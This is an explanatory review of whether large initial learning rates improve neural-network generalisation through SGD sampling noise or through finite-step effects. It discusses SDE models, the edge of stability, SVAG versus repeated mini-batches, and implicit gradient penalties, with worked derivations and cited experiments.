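# Large initial learning rates and mini-batch sampling in SGD: which helps generalisation, and why

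## What is the puzzle about large initial learning rates?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss L(θ) measures how badly its outputs fit a set of N training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a little the other way, again and again. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every update is expensive. SGD instead takes a small subset of B examples, called a mini-batch, computes the gradient gₜ on that subset alone, and applies the update

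θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The factor η is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training often runs for many epochs (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, in the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). When B = N, every step uses the whole training set, and the method becomes full-batch gradient descent.

Practitioners rarely keep η fixed. They usually start with a large value and lower it later, either gradually or in a few sharp drops, which is called annealing. They judge the result by training loss and test accuracy. Training loss measures how well the network fits the training examples, and reducing it is called optimisation. Test accuracy is the share of new examples that the network classifies correctly, and doing this well is called generalisation.

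Li, Wei and Ma (2020) show the puzzle with two training curves in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. They trained a WideResNet16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One run started at a learning rate of η = 0.1, the usual setting for this network, and the other at 0.01. Both lasted 200 epochs and multiplied the learning rate by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 150. For the first 60 epochs, the run that started at 0.01 was ahead on both the training images and a validation set kept out of training. After the first cut, the accuracy of the run that started at 0.1 jumped, and it finished at 90.41% on the validation images, against 84.93% for the other run. These are single trials, but the gap is wide and recurs elsewhere in the paper. In further runs, the large initial rate reached about 90% against 83%, and with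 only 10,000 training images, 76% against 65%.

At epoch 59, the large-rate network was worse than the other on both counts, yet continuing from it at a lower rate gave a better final result. This could not happen if the loss were strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), because both runs would then end at the same minimum. The loss of a neural network has many minima, so the early phase can affect where training ends up. Li, Wei and Ma attribute the effect to the order in which the network learns different kinds of pattern; others have pointed to flatter minima.

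Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) found in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* that only a narrow range of initial learning rates, slightly above the highest rate at which training still converges, gave the best final networks.

### Optimisation and generalisation can part ways

A large learning rate can also speed up optimisation, which is a separate benefit from better generalisation. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) proves that, for some simple models and two-layer networks, large rates speed up training with random mini-batches as they do with full batches. Early in training, the high rate quickly moves the parameters into a region where the same rate is stable. The theorem concerns training loss, so it does not explain the CIFAR-10 curves, where the large rate was slower to fit the training images but did better on new ones.

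Lower training loss can also come with lower test accuracy. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 updates at several batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each. Test accuracy fell from 94.9% at a batch size of 2,048 to 92.5% at 16,384, even though the very large batches reached lower training loss.

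Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A linear model receives one training point with label 1. One coordinate of the point carries the useful signal, with squared size γ, and the other d coordinates are nuisance with total squared size d. The model starts from zero and takes a single SGD step. Its squared errors are then

training error = ((γ + d)η − 1)²

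test error = (γη − 1)² + dη²

on a scale where a model that always outputs zero scores 1 on both. Take γ = 100 and d = 1,000. The learning rate that fits the training point exactly is 1/1,100, and it leaves a test error of about 0.83, hardly better than predicting nothing. A rate ten times larger brings the test error down to 0.09 and drives the training error up to 81. The useful coordinate is such a small part of the training point that a step long enough to get its weight right overshoots the label badly. Ranade and Sahai show that a full pass of SGD over many such points can behave in the same way. It is a deliberately stylised linear model, and the overshoot depends on never revisiting an example, so it cannot stand in for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. It does establish that a learning rate can be bad for one outcome and good for the other.

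### One factor multiplies both signal and noise

The mini-batch gradient is the full-batch gradient plus an error due to sampling:

gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ

The sampling noise ξₜ averages to zero. Its covariance is roughly Σ/B, where Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another, so larger batches give less noise. Substituting this into the update gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) − ηξₜ

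In each SGD update, the learning rate multiplies both the full-batch gradient and the noise from mini-batch sampling. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) calls this an entanglement. This is the main reason it is hard to tell why large learning rates help generalisation.

Their appendix compares one update at learning rate kη with k updates at learning rate η, each on a fresh mini-batch, assuming that the gradients barely change along the way. The signal moves the parameters equally far in both cases. The single large update multiplies one draw of noise by k, so its variance is k² times that of one small update. Over the k small updates, independent draws partly cancel, so the variance grows only by a factor of k. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, one large update has ten times the noise variance of ten small updates combined. Li,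 Wei and Ma's slower run therefore took shorter steps and accumulated less noise than the faster one, and the accuracy curves alone do not show which difference lowered its accuracy by five points.

The same arithmetic leads to a widely used model of SGD. Measure training time as τ = ηt, where t counts updates. One unit of τ takes 1/η updates, each adding noise with covariance η²Σ/B, which comes to (η/B)Σ in total. If η is small, the path of the parameters resembles the solution of a stochastic differential equation, an equation for smooth motion with continual random kicks:

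dθ = −∇L(θ) dτ + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term is steady descent and the second is sampling noise. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) points out that learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through the ratio η/B, which is the noise scale. That name comes from *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), which also includes the training set size as a factor. Smith and colleagues call η/B the temperature.

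If the equation holds, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should leave the outcome unchanged after the same number of epochs. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) reports that annealing η lowers the noise scale, and that increasing the batch size at constant η lowers it just as well. The jump in accuracy at epoch 60 is therefore as ambiguous as the phase before it, because cutting η made the updates both smaller and less noisy.

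The equation is least well supported in the large-rate phase, which is the phase we need to explain. Smith and colleagues derive it by assuming that single-example gradients are independent, that extreme values are not too common, and that the batch is large but still small compared with the training set. They also expect SGD to follow the equation only when η is well below the limit at which training becomes unstable. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, add that the formal proofs cover only learning rates far smaller than those used in practice.

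### Sharpness and the stability threshold

The differential equation has no jumps in it. Real updates do jump, and a one-dimensional example shows why their length matters. Take the loss f(x) = ½ax², a parabola with curvature a and its minimum at zero. Its gradient is ax, so gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

Every update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. When a exceeds 2/η, each update lands further away on the other side of the minimum. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8 and the iterates converge; at η = 0.11 it is −1.2 and they diverge.

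With many parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) takes the place of a. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent behaves along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors as it does in one dimension, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes unstable first. That eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and 2/η is the stability threshold. For plain gradient descent, the threshold is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01. Near a minimum with sharpness 50, gradient descent would therefore converge at a learning rate of 0.01 but move away from the minimum at 0.1.

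Neural networks are not quadratic, and their training does not simply diverge when it reaches the threshold. Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates over short stretches but still falls over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability. When one image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal updates, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A large learning rate thus keeps training out of regions that a small one can enter, even without random sampling. Under SGD, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, and it depends on batch size as well as learning rate. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness, as they define it, is connected with generalisation.

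### Three claims that often run together

One claim is that a large learning rate helps because it amplifies sampling noise. On this view the noise scale is what matters, so a small learning rate should do equally well once something else restores the missing noise. The batch-size experiments of Smith and colleagues support the premise that noise improves generalisation, at least in some networks, but leave open whether a large learning rate does anything more. Li, Malladi and Arora tested that more directly with an algorithm that divides the learning rate by a number l and multiplies the gradient variance by l, which shrinks the steps but keeps the corresponding differential equation the same. On image tasks, test accuracy stayed level as they moved from ordinary SGD towards the continuous limit, whereas it should have dropped if large steps were essential.

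A rival claim is that large updates have finite-step effects, which come from moving in discrete jumps and which extra noise cannot reproduce. The clearest example is the stability threshold, which depends on η but not on B. Mohtashami and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, arguing that sampling noise is not sufficient to explain good training and that the large learning rate is itself essential. They prove that on certain functions with a good and a bad minimum, full-batch gradient descent almost surely reaches the good one at a large rate, but can get stuck in the bad one at a small rate. They do not address whether such minima generalise better in real networks. This claim and the noise claim could both be partly true. Changing the batch size B at a fixed η is one way to tell them apart, because it alters the noise but not the threshold.

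The way mini-batches are chosen may also matter, whatever the values of η and B. Theory usually assumes sampling with replacement, in which every draw is independent and an example may turn up twice in an epoch or not at all. In practice, most training uses random reshuffling, which puts the examples in a new random order each epoch and uses each one exactly once. If the parameters hardly moved during a reshuffled epoch, the sampling noise would add up to zero, because the single-example gradients would average out to the full gradient. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) compared the two schemes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, at the same learning rate and batch size. Sampling without replacement markedly reduced the spread between repeated runs and made successive updates correlated, so the noise scale does not fully describe the noise.

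The evidence that reshuffling is better mostly concerns optimisation. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proves that on smooth convex problems reshuffling has a guaranteed convergence rate no worse than that of sampling with replacement at any reasonable learning rate, and strictly better when the learning rate is small enough. *Muon Attains O(ε⁻³) Iteration Complexity under Shuffling* (2026) reports a similar advantage when training the language model GPT-2 small for three epochs with the Muon optimiser instead of SGD. In the later epochs, reshuffling reached a lower training loss than sampling with replacement, but so did a fixed, unshuffled order. In that experiment, using every batch once per epoch seems to have mattered more than randomising their order.

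*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) bears more directly on which solution training finds. It reports that SGD moved towards the solution with the smallest parameters whether it sampled with replacement or reshuffled the data, though reshuffling was faster and had less variance. Gradient descent with artificial noise did not move towards that solution. This is a reason for caution about experiments that replace mini-batches with generic random noise, since such noise may lack a property that matters.

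## Can extra sampling noise make up for a small learning rate?

The simplest way to restore the noise lost by using a small learning rate η is to shrink the mini-batch size B in the same proportion, which keeps η/B fixed. But B can't go below 1, and shrinking it interferes with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current mini-batch. Two groups added noise in other ways and reached opposite conclusions. Mohtashami and colleagues used each mini-batch several times in a row and concluded that noise cannot replace a large learning rate. Li, Malladi and Arora combined pairs of mini-batches in a way that exaggerates their differences, and found that the added noise could replace a large learning rate in most of their tests.

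### Repeating each mini-batch

Mohtashami and colleagues call their method SGD with repeats. It takes k updates at learning rate η/k on each mini-batch before drawing the next one. With k = 1 it is ordinary SGD.

The previous section showed that k updates with learning rate η/k on fresh mini-batches accumulate only 1/k of the noise variance of one update with learning rate η. If all k updates use the same mini-batch, their errors point the same way and add up, so the variance equals that of the single large update.

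The experiment trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. It compared three set-ups:

- ordinary SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 epochs
- ordinary SGD at 0.001 for 2,000 epochs, so that the shorter updates had time to cover the same ground
- SGD with repeats at 0.001 and k = 10 for 200 epochs, which takes as many updates as the 2,000-epoch run

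The run with repeats started from the same parameters as the large-rate run and used the same mini-batches in the same order. All three set-ups used momentum of 0.9, which carries most of the previous update over into the next one, and weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. They also cut the learning rate tenfold at 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through training. The run with repeats then had ten more epochs in which it used each mini-batch only once, in case it had overfitted to the last few mini-batches.

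Averaged over three runs, the large learning rate gave the best test accuracy and the small one the worst, while the small rate with repeats fell in between. Mohtashami and colleagues attribute the improvement from repeats to noise, and the remaining gap to the learning rate itself. They published accuracy curves without final figures, so the size of each effect is hard to determine. Ending the repeats earlier, at epoch 71, 101 or 131, brought no significant improvement. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes.

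Another run in their appendix complicates this reading. Without momentum or weight decay, and with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005, the gap between the large and small rates remained, but repeating mini-batches did not narrow it at all. Either noise does not help in that setting, or repeated mini-batches do not produce the kind of noise that does.

There is some reason to suspect the second, because the variances match only if the gradient barely changes during the k updates. Suppose the loss on one mini-batch is a parabola with curvature a. A single update at learning rate η covers a fraction ηa of the distance to the minimum, while ten updates at η/10 cover 1 − (1 − ηa/10)¹⁰. These fractions are close when ηa = 0.1 (10% and 9.6%) but far apart when ηa = 1 (100% and 65%). In steep directions, then, repeated updates add less noise than the single large step they are meant to imitate, and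 this missing noise could account for some of the remaining gap in accuracy.

### A function on which noise is not enough

Mohtashami and colleagues also prove (Proposition 3) that noise cannot always replace a large learning rate. The proof uses a function of one variable with two valleys, a wide one with its minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of 2, and a narrow one with a higher minimum at x = 4.1 and a curvature of 900. A ridge at x = 3.1 separates them. The proof models SGD as gradient descent with a random number between −σ and σ added to every gradient.

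With a learning rate between 0.4 and 0.5, some noise level σ brings training to the wide valley from any starting point and keeps it there. With a learning rate below 1/900, no σ does this for runs that start in the narrow valley.

With short steps, noise strong enough to push training out of the narrow valley is far too strong for training to settle in the wide one, because the narrow valley is much steeper. At the narrow valley's inner edge, 0.4 from its lowest point, the slope is 900 × 0.4 = 360, so noise of up to 360 can never carry training past that edge. The wide valley extends from −2.9 to 2.9, and the slope at its edges is only 5.8 in size, so any noise stronger than 5.8 will eventually push training out again.

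A large learning rate can take training out of the narrow valley without strong noise. At η = 0.45, the factor 1 − ηa is −404 in the narrow valley, so each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 400. In the wide valley the factor is 0.1, and training settles quickly. The proof sets the noise level σ between 5.1 and 5.5, just below the level that would push training out of the wide valley.

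A single function is enough to refute the claim that noise can always replace a large learning rate, but it does not show how often such landscapes occur in neural network training. Real sampling noise varies with position and direction. Mohtashami and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may not represent it accurately, though they expect the result to carry over.

The proposition also assumes that the noise strength stays constant throughout the run. If the noise began above 360 and later fell below 5.8, training at a small learning rate could cross the ridge and then settle in the wide valley, although the crossing might take a very long time. The function also doesn't involve any test data. If the better solution lay in the narrow valley, training at the large learning rate would miss it.

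### Shrinking the learning rate while preserving the noise

The algorithm of Li, Malladi and Arora is called SVAG, short for stochastic variance amplified gradient. For each update it draws two independent mini-batches, with gradients gₜ and gₜ′, and combines them:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/l) [ ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) gₜ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) gₜ′ ]

With l = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, and the method is ordinary SGD. With l = 10 they are about 2.68 and −1.68, so the update overweights one mini-batch's gradient and subtracts a multiple of the other's, which magnifies the difference between them.

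The weights always add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to

¼(1 + √(2l − 1))² + ¼(1 − √(2l − 1))² = ½(1 + 2l − 1) = l

so the combined gradient has l times the variance of a single mini-batch gradient. One update at learning rate η/l then has noise covariance (η/l)² × lΣ/B = η²Σ/(lB). Over l updates with fresh mini-batches this adds up to η²Σ/B, the same as one SGD update at the full rate. The price is l times as many updates, each needing two gradients.

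Li, Malladi and Arora prove that as l grows, SVAG approaches the stochastic differential equation introduced in the previous section, with an error proportional to 1/l. Their proof allows the original η to be as large as those used in practice, whereas earlier proofs required it to be tiny. But the theorem assumes a degree of smoothness that deep networks often lack.

If lowering η and B by the same factor leaves the outcome unchanged, that is only weak evidence for the differential equation. Li, Malladi and Arora construct an example with skewed, non-Gaussian noise in which this scaling does not change the outcome at all, yet the equation predicts a different outcome. SVAG, by contrast, removes both the large steps and the non-Gaussian part of the noise as l increases.

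On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 128 and a starting learning rate of 0.8, accuracy under SVAG stayed close to that of SGD on several networks. These included PreResNet-32 (a 32-layer relative of ResNet-18) with two kinds of normalisation, a version four times as wide, and VGG16 (an older design) with and without normalisation. Accuracy also stayed close when the learning rate rose and fell in cycles, and whether sampling was with replacement, without replacement or by random reshuffling.

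SVAG did not match SGD in a few settings. When PreResNet-32 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024, SVAG converged to a different accuracy curve from SGD's. The same happened with large batches on a dataset of house-number photographs, and on CIFAR-100 in networks with group normalisation, which rescales signals within each example instead of across the mini-batch. These exceptions give little support to the view that large steps help. On CIFAR-100, accuracy improved as l increased, and Li, Malladi and Arora observe that when batch size and learning rate grow together, SGD eventually gets worse while the differential equation still does well.

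Their theory explains why the differential equation can fail to match SGD at large batch sizes. In a fully normalised network, multiplying all the parameters by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the parameter vector, so every gradient step makes that vector longer. Each SGD step increases the squared length by η² times the sum of the squared length of the full-batch gradient and the noise variance. The differential equation includes only the noise term, so it can match SGD only when noise dominates, and large batches reduce the noise. If a match requires the main quantities to stay within a factor of √2 of each other, it must fail once the noise variance drops below the squared length of the full-batch gradient.

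In a separate test, Li, Malladi and Arora kept the learning rate at 0.8 and replaced the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent with no noise. At that learning rate, noise raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and the shape of its distribution beyond the covariance seemed to matter little.

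*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) argues that SVAG and SGD share the same differential equation, so their agreement does not by itself confirm that the equation describes either of them. This is a fair objection to using SVAG to test the equation, but it matters less for whether extra noise can make up for a small learning rate, because SVAG itself lowers the learning rate and restores the noise.

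A more serious limitation is that SVAG may not have lowered the learning rate enough to reach the range where Mohtashami and colleagues found a loss of accuracy. Li, Malladi and Arora started from a learning rate of 0.8 and saw SVAG converge at small values of l. With l = 8, for instance, the learning rate would be 0.1, which many image classifiers use as their normal large setting, although learning rates are hard to compare between networks with different normalisation.

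A third experiment, in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), also suggests that noise can make up for a small learning rate. It simulated a noisy differential equation at one tenth of SGD's learning rate for ten times as many updates, and the training and test losses behaved much as they did under SGD. But this is a weaker test than SVAG, because the noise strength depended on the loss in the matching SGD run and on a constant chosen separately for each setting to make the training curves agree.

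### Why the two experiments might disagree

Normalisation is an obvious difference, since Mohtashami and colleagues left it out and most of the SVAG networks had it. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because SVAG also matched SGD on VGG16 without normalisation.

Momentum could have distorted the main experiment with repeats. Momentum of 0.9 averages gradients over roughly the last ten updates. Those updates used ten different mini-batches in the large-rate run, but only one or two in the run with repeats. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extends SVAG to optimisers that keep running averages of the gradient, and rescales the averaging constants whenever it shrinks the learning rate. Mohtashami and colleagues instead kept momentum at 0.9 throughout the main experiment. The gap did not disappear when they removed momentum, but that run also dropped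 weight decay, which Li, Malladi and Arora used, so the settings of the two experiments never fully matched.

The noise also differs in how long it persists. Repeated mini-batches produce errors that stay the same for k updates, while SVAG draws new ones at every update. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) studies a variant of SGD in which examples remain in the mini-batch for a set time, and measures the effective temperature of training as a function of both that time and the batch size.

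Near a simple minimum, though, this persistence makes little difference. Suppose that all mini-batch losses are parabolas with the same curvature a and differ only in where their minima lie. Without momentum, the parameter fluctuates around the average minimum, and its variance has an exact formula for each method. The table gives that variance as a multiple of the variance of the mini-batch minima. For repeats, it is measured at the end of each set of ten updates.

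| ηa | SGD at η | SVAG, l = 10 | Repeats, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 | 9.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

All three methods fluctuate by similar amounts in directions of low curvature. As ηa approaches 2, the stability threshold, SGD at the full learning rate fluctuates much more, and neither substitute reproduces this. The two substitutes, SVAG and repeats, stay close to each other in every row, so persistence alone does not explain why one matched SGD's accuracy and the other did not. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) works out the fluctuations near a minimum in more detail and explains why scaling the learning rate and batch size proportionally fails when the learning rate is large or the batch is small.

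The two methods differ much more when curvature varies between mini-batches. Suppose one mini-batch in ten has a curvature of 100, the other nine are flat, and all share a minimum at zero. Under SGD, the average squared distance from the minimum grows once η exceeds 0.02, because the steep mini-batch then causes ever larger overshoots. SVAG with l = 10 raises this limit on the original η only to 0.022, because it amplifies the variation in curvature along with the rest of the noise. Ten repeats raise it to 0.2, because each small update on the steep mini-batch is stable up to that point.

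SVAG therefore preserves an instability that repeats remove. This could explain the disagreement if the instability is part of why large learning rates help. The example is only suggestive, because rare excursions can dominate an average squared distance. Neither group tested the idea on its networks.

### Noise and long steps may act together

Later work on curvature makes this explanation more plausible. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient:

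batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of one mini-batch's loss, and E is the average over mini-batches. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and house-number images, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there, whatever the batch size. The sharpness of the full training loss levelled off below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches. The limit on curvature under SGD thus depends on both the learning rate and how mini-batches differ.

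Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that differential equations and gradient descent with injected noise behave qualitatively differently from mini-batch SGD and can be misleading models of it. This is in tension with the SVAG results but does not directly contradict them, because Li, Malladi and Arora compared only accuracy curves, and two methods can reach the same accuracy in regions of different curvature.

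*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers a theory of how noise lowers sharpness. Noise along the steepest direction makes the parameters swing more widely across the valley, and wider swings push training more strongly towards flatter regions. The predicted gap between 2/η and the sharpness at which SGD settles is

ΔS = ηβσᵤ² / (4α)

where σᵤ² is the noise variance along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which training would otherwise increase sharpness, and β is the strength of the push towards flatter regions. The formula gives no gap when there is no noise, and experiments on four types of network confirmed how the gap changes with batch size.

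If this theory is right, part of the effect of noise comes from the overshooting that long steps cause. The benefit of a large learning rate then can't be split into separate contributions from noise and step length. Mohtashami and colleagues assumed that it could when they attributed to noise whatever benefit the repeats recovered.

A large learning rate can also help without sampling noise. In the linear model of Ranade and Sahai, it improves test error even though training goes through the data in a fixed order, with no randomness. None of these later papers applies SVAG and repeated mini-batches to the same network. Testing both at matching learning rates, and recording batch sharpness as well as accuracy, would show whether the instability that SVAG preserves accounts for its better results.

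## Can training generalise as well without random sampling?

SVAG and repeated mini-batches restore noise to training with short steps. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did the opposite, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with long steps and no sampling noise. After several changes to the training recipe, full-batch gradient descent matched SGD's accuracy of about 95.7%. One change added a term to the loss that penalises large gradients. This term comes from a calculation of how finite steps affect training, and the result is hard to interpret without that calculation.

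### Finite steps act like a penalty on the gradient

If the learning rate were infinitely small, the parameters would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ). Gradient descent leaves this path at every update because it holds one direction for the whole step while the gradient changes. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a different smooth path that the updates follow more closely.

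One update covers a training time of η. Over that time, gradient flow takes the parameters from θ to

θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + terms of order η³

where H is the Hessian at the starting point. The second-order term reflects the change in the gradient along the way. Gradient descent goes to θ − η∇L and has no such term, so it ends up displaced from the flow by −(η²/2)H∇L. By the chain rule, H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², and the displacement is therefore

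−(η²/4) ∇‖∇L‖²

which points towards places where the gradient is smaller. Spreading this displacement evenly over the time η gives the gradient flow of a modified loss:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The added term is the implicit gradient penalty. After one update, gradient descent differs from gradient flow on L by a distance of order η², but from gradient flow on L̃ by only order η³.

Each update is exactly −η∇L, so it contains no penalty term. The penalty appears only when we compare the update with gradient flow over a time η.

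A parabola L = ½ax² shows how good the approximation is. Its modified loss is ½a(1 + ηa/2)x², so every path multiplies x by a fixed factor over a time η. Gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηa, the plain flow by e^(−ηa), and the corrected flow by e^(−ηa(1 + ηa/2)). At a learning rate of 0.1, these factors are:

| Curvature a | Gradient descent | Plain flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
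| 10 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At a curvature of 2, the correction removes most of the error. At 25, it fails because gradient descent overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, further away than it started, while the corrected flow has almost reached the minimum. A smooth flow in one dimension cannot cross the minimum, so no penalty of this kind can describe overshooting.

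Adding more terms doesn't help. On a parabola, the flow that matches gradient descent exactly has the rate

−ln(1 − ηa)/η = a + ηa²/2 + η²a³/3 + …

and the implicit gradient penalty supplies the second term. The series converges only when a is below 1/η, half the stability threshold. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the corresponding limit for a neural network, but they judged from their experiments that it covers much of the range of learning rates in ordinary use. The parabola gives some reason for doubt. Full-batch training often runs at the edge of stability, where the sharpness is about 2/η, so the expansion is likely to break down in the steepest directions even if it holds in the others.

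The penalty also can't move training from one basin to another. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of L remains a local minimum of L̃. The penalty can change the path training takes and, when many minima are connected, the minimum it reaches.

Their smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and a model that outputs abx for a single training example (x, y). The minima form a curve, ab = y/x, and the sharpness on that curve is x²(a² + b²), so the flattest minima are those where a and b are equal in size. Write r = y − abx for the current error. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, but a gradient descent update turns it into

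(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²x²)

At moderate learning rates, each update therefore makes a and b more equal and moves training towards a flatter minimum. The effect grows with η and involves no randomness. In simulations, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates ended at minima with smaller parameters, until the rate was so large that the iterates jumped from side to side.

Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks trained with larger learning rates reached higher peak test accuracy and had smaller gradients at that peak. A large learning rate has many effects, so this correlation is weak evidence for the penalty. For a more direct check, they added the penalty to the loss with its own coefficient. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by more than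 12%, though they present the run as an initial demonstration.

### Mini-batches add a second part to the penalty

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. Suppose an epoch consists of m = N/B mini-batches, each used once, and let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on mini-batch i. To second order, one epoch takes the parameters to

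θ − η Σᵢ gᵢ + η² Σ(i before j) Hⱼgᵢ

The last sum is there because each update shifts the parameters and so alters the gradients of the mini-batches that come later. Averaged over all possible orders, each pair comes first half the time, and the sum becomes half the total of Hⱼgᵢ over all pairs with i ≠ j. Gradient flow on the full loss, followed for the same time mη, has half the total over all pairs including i = j. SGD lacks the terms in which a mini-batch responds to its own update. The missing amount is

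−(η²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢgᵢ = −(η²/4) ∇ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

and dividing by the time mη gives the modified loss

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4m) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

SGD thus penalises the gradient of each mini-batch, on average, and not only the gradient of the full loss. Because the errors gᵢ − ∇L add up to zero over an epoch, the penalty splits into two parts. Averaged over random ways of forming the mini-batches, it is

(η/4) ‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · tr Σ

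where tr Σ is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The first part is the penalty of Barrett and Dherin. The second is zero when B = N, so it exists only because training uses mini-batches. The learning rate multiplies both.

The relative size of the two parts depends heavily on the batch size. For example, if there are 50,000 training examples and the variance tr Σ is 1,000 times ‖∇L‖², the variance part is about eight times as large as the full-gradient part at a batch size of 128, but only 4% as large at 16,384. At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, but the single-example gradients may be nonzero and cancel out. The variance part then still pushes the parameters towards a place where those gradients agree. If the network fits every example perfectly, both parts vanish.

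The variance part makes the noise scale harder to interpret. When the training set is large, the coefficient of the variance part is η/4B, so it depends on the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, as the random noise in the differential equation. If accuracy stays constant when η and B grow in proportion, the cause could be either the noise or the penalty. The penalty does not need random sampling. Smith, Dherin and colleagues point out that running through the mini-batches in a fixed order and then in reverse has the same effect as averaging over all orders, so a run with no randomness in its batch order would also follow the modified loss.

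They tested the penalty on a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation or momentum, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate. The best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. They then lowered the rate to 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) and added the mini-batch penalty to the loss, with a coefficient λ in place of the learning rate η. Test accuracy rose well above that of the unpenalised run at the same rate, and the best λ was again 2⁻⁶. With this penalty, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both training and test accuracy. On a set of clothing images, however, the best λ was eight times the best learning rate.

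The match on CIFAR-10 is closer than the theory can guarantee. The expansion requires mη to be small, but at a batch size of 32 an epoch has about 1,560 updates, so mη is about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith, Dherin and colleagues call this an extreme approximation and say that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates. Their experiment shows that an explicit penalty can reproduce much of the effect of a large learning rate, but it doesn't show that the penalty can replace random sampling, because training still used mini-batches.

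The same expansion applies to SGD with repeats, the method behind the claim that noise cannot replace a large learning rate. Taking k updates at rate η/k on one mini-batch leads to

θ − ηg + (η²/2)(1 − 1/k) Hg

so the repeats restore all but a fraction 1/k of the term in which the mini-batch responds to its own update. Smith, Dherin and colleagues prove that the penalty shrinks by the same factor, to (η/4km) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖². Repeats at a small learning rate therefore keep the first-order noise but lose most of the penalty, both the full-gradient part and the variance part.

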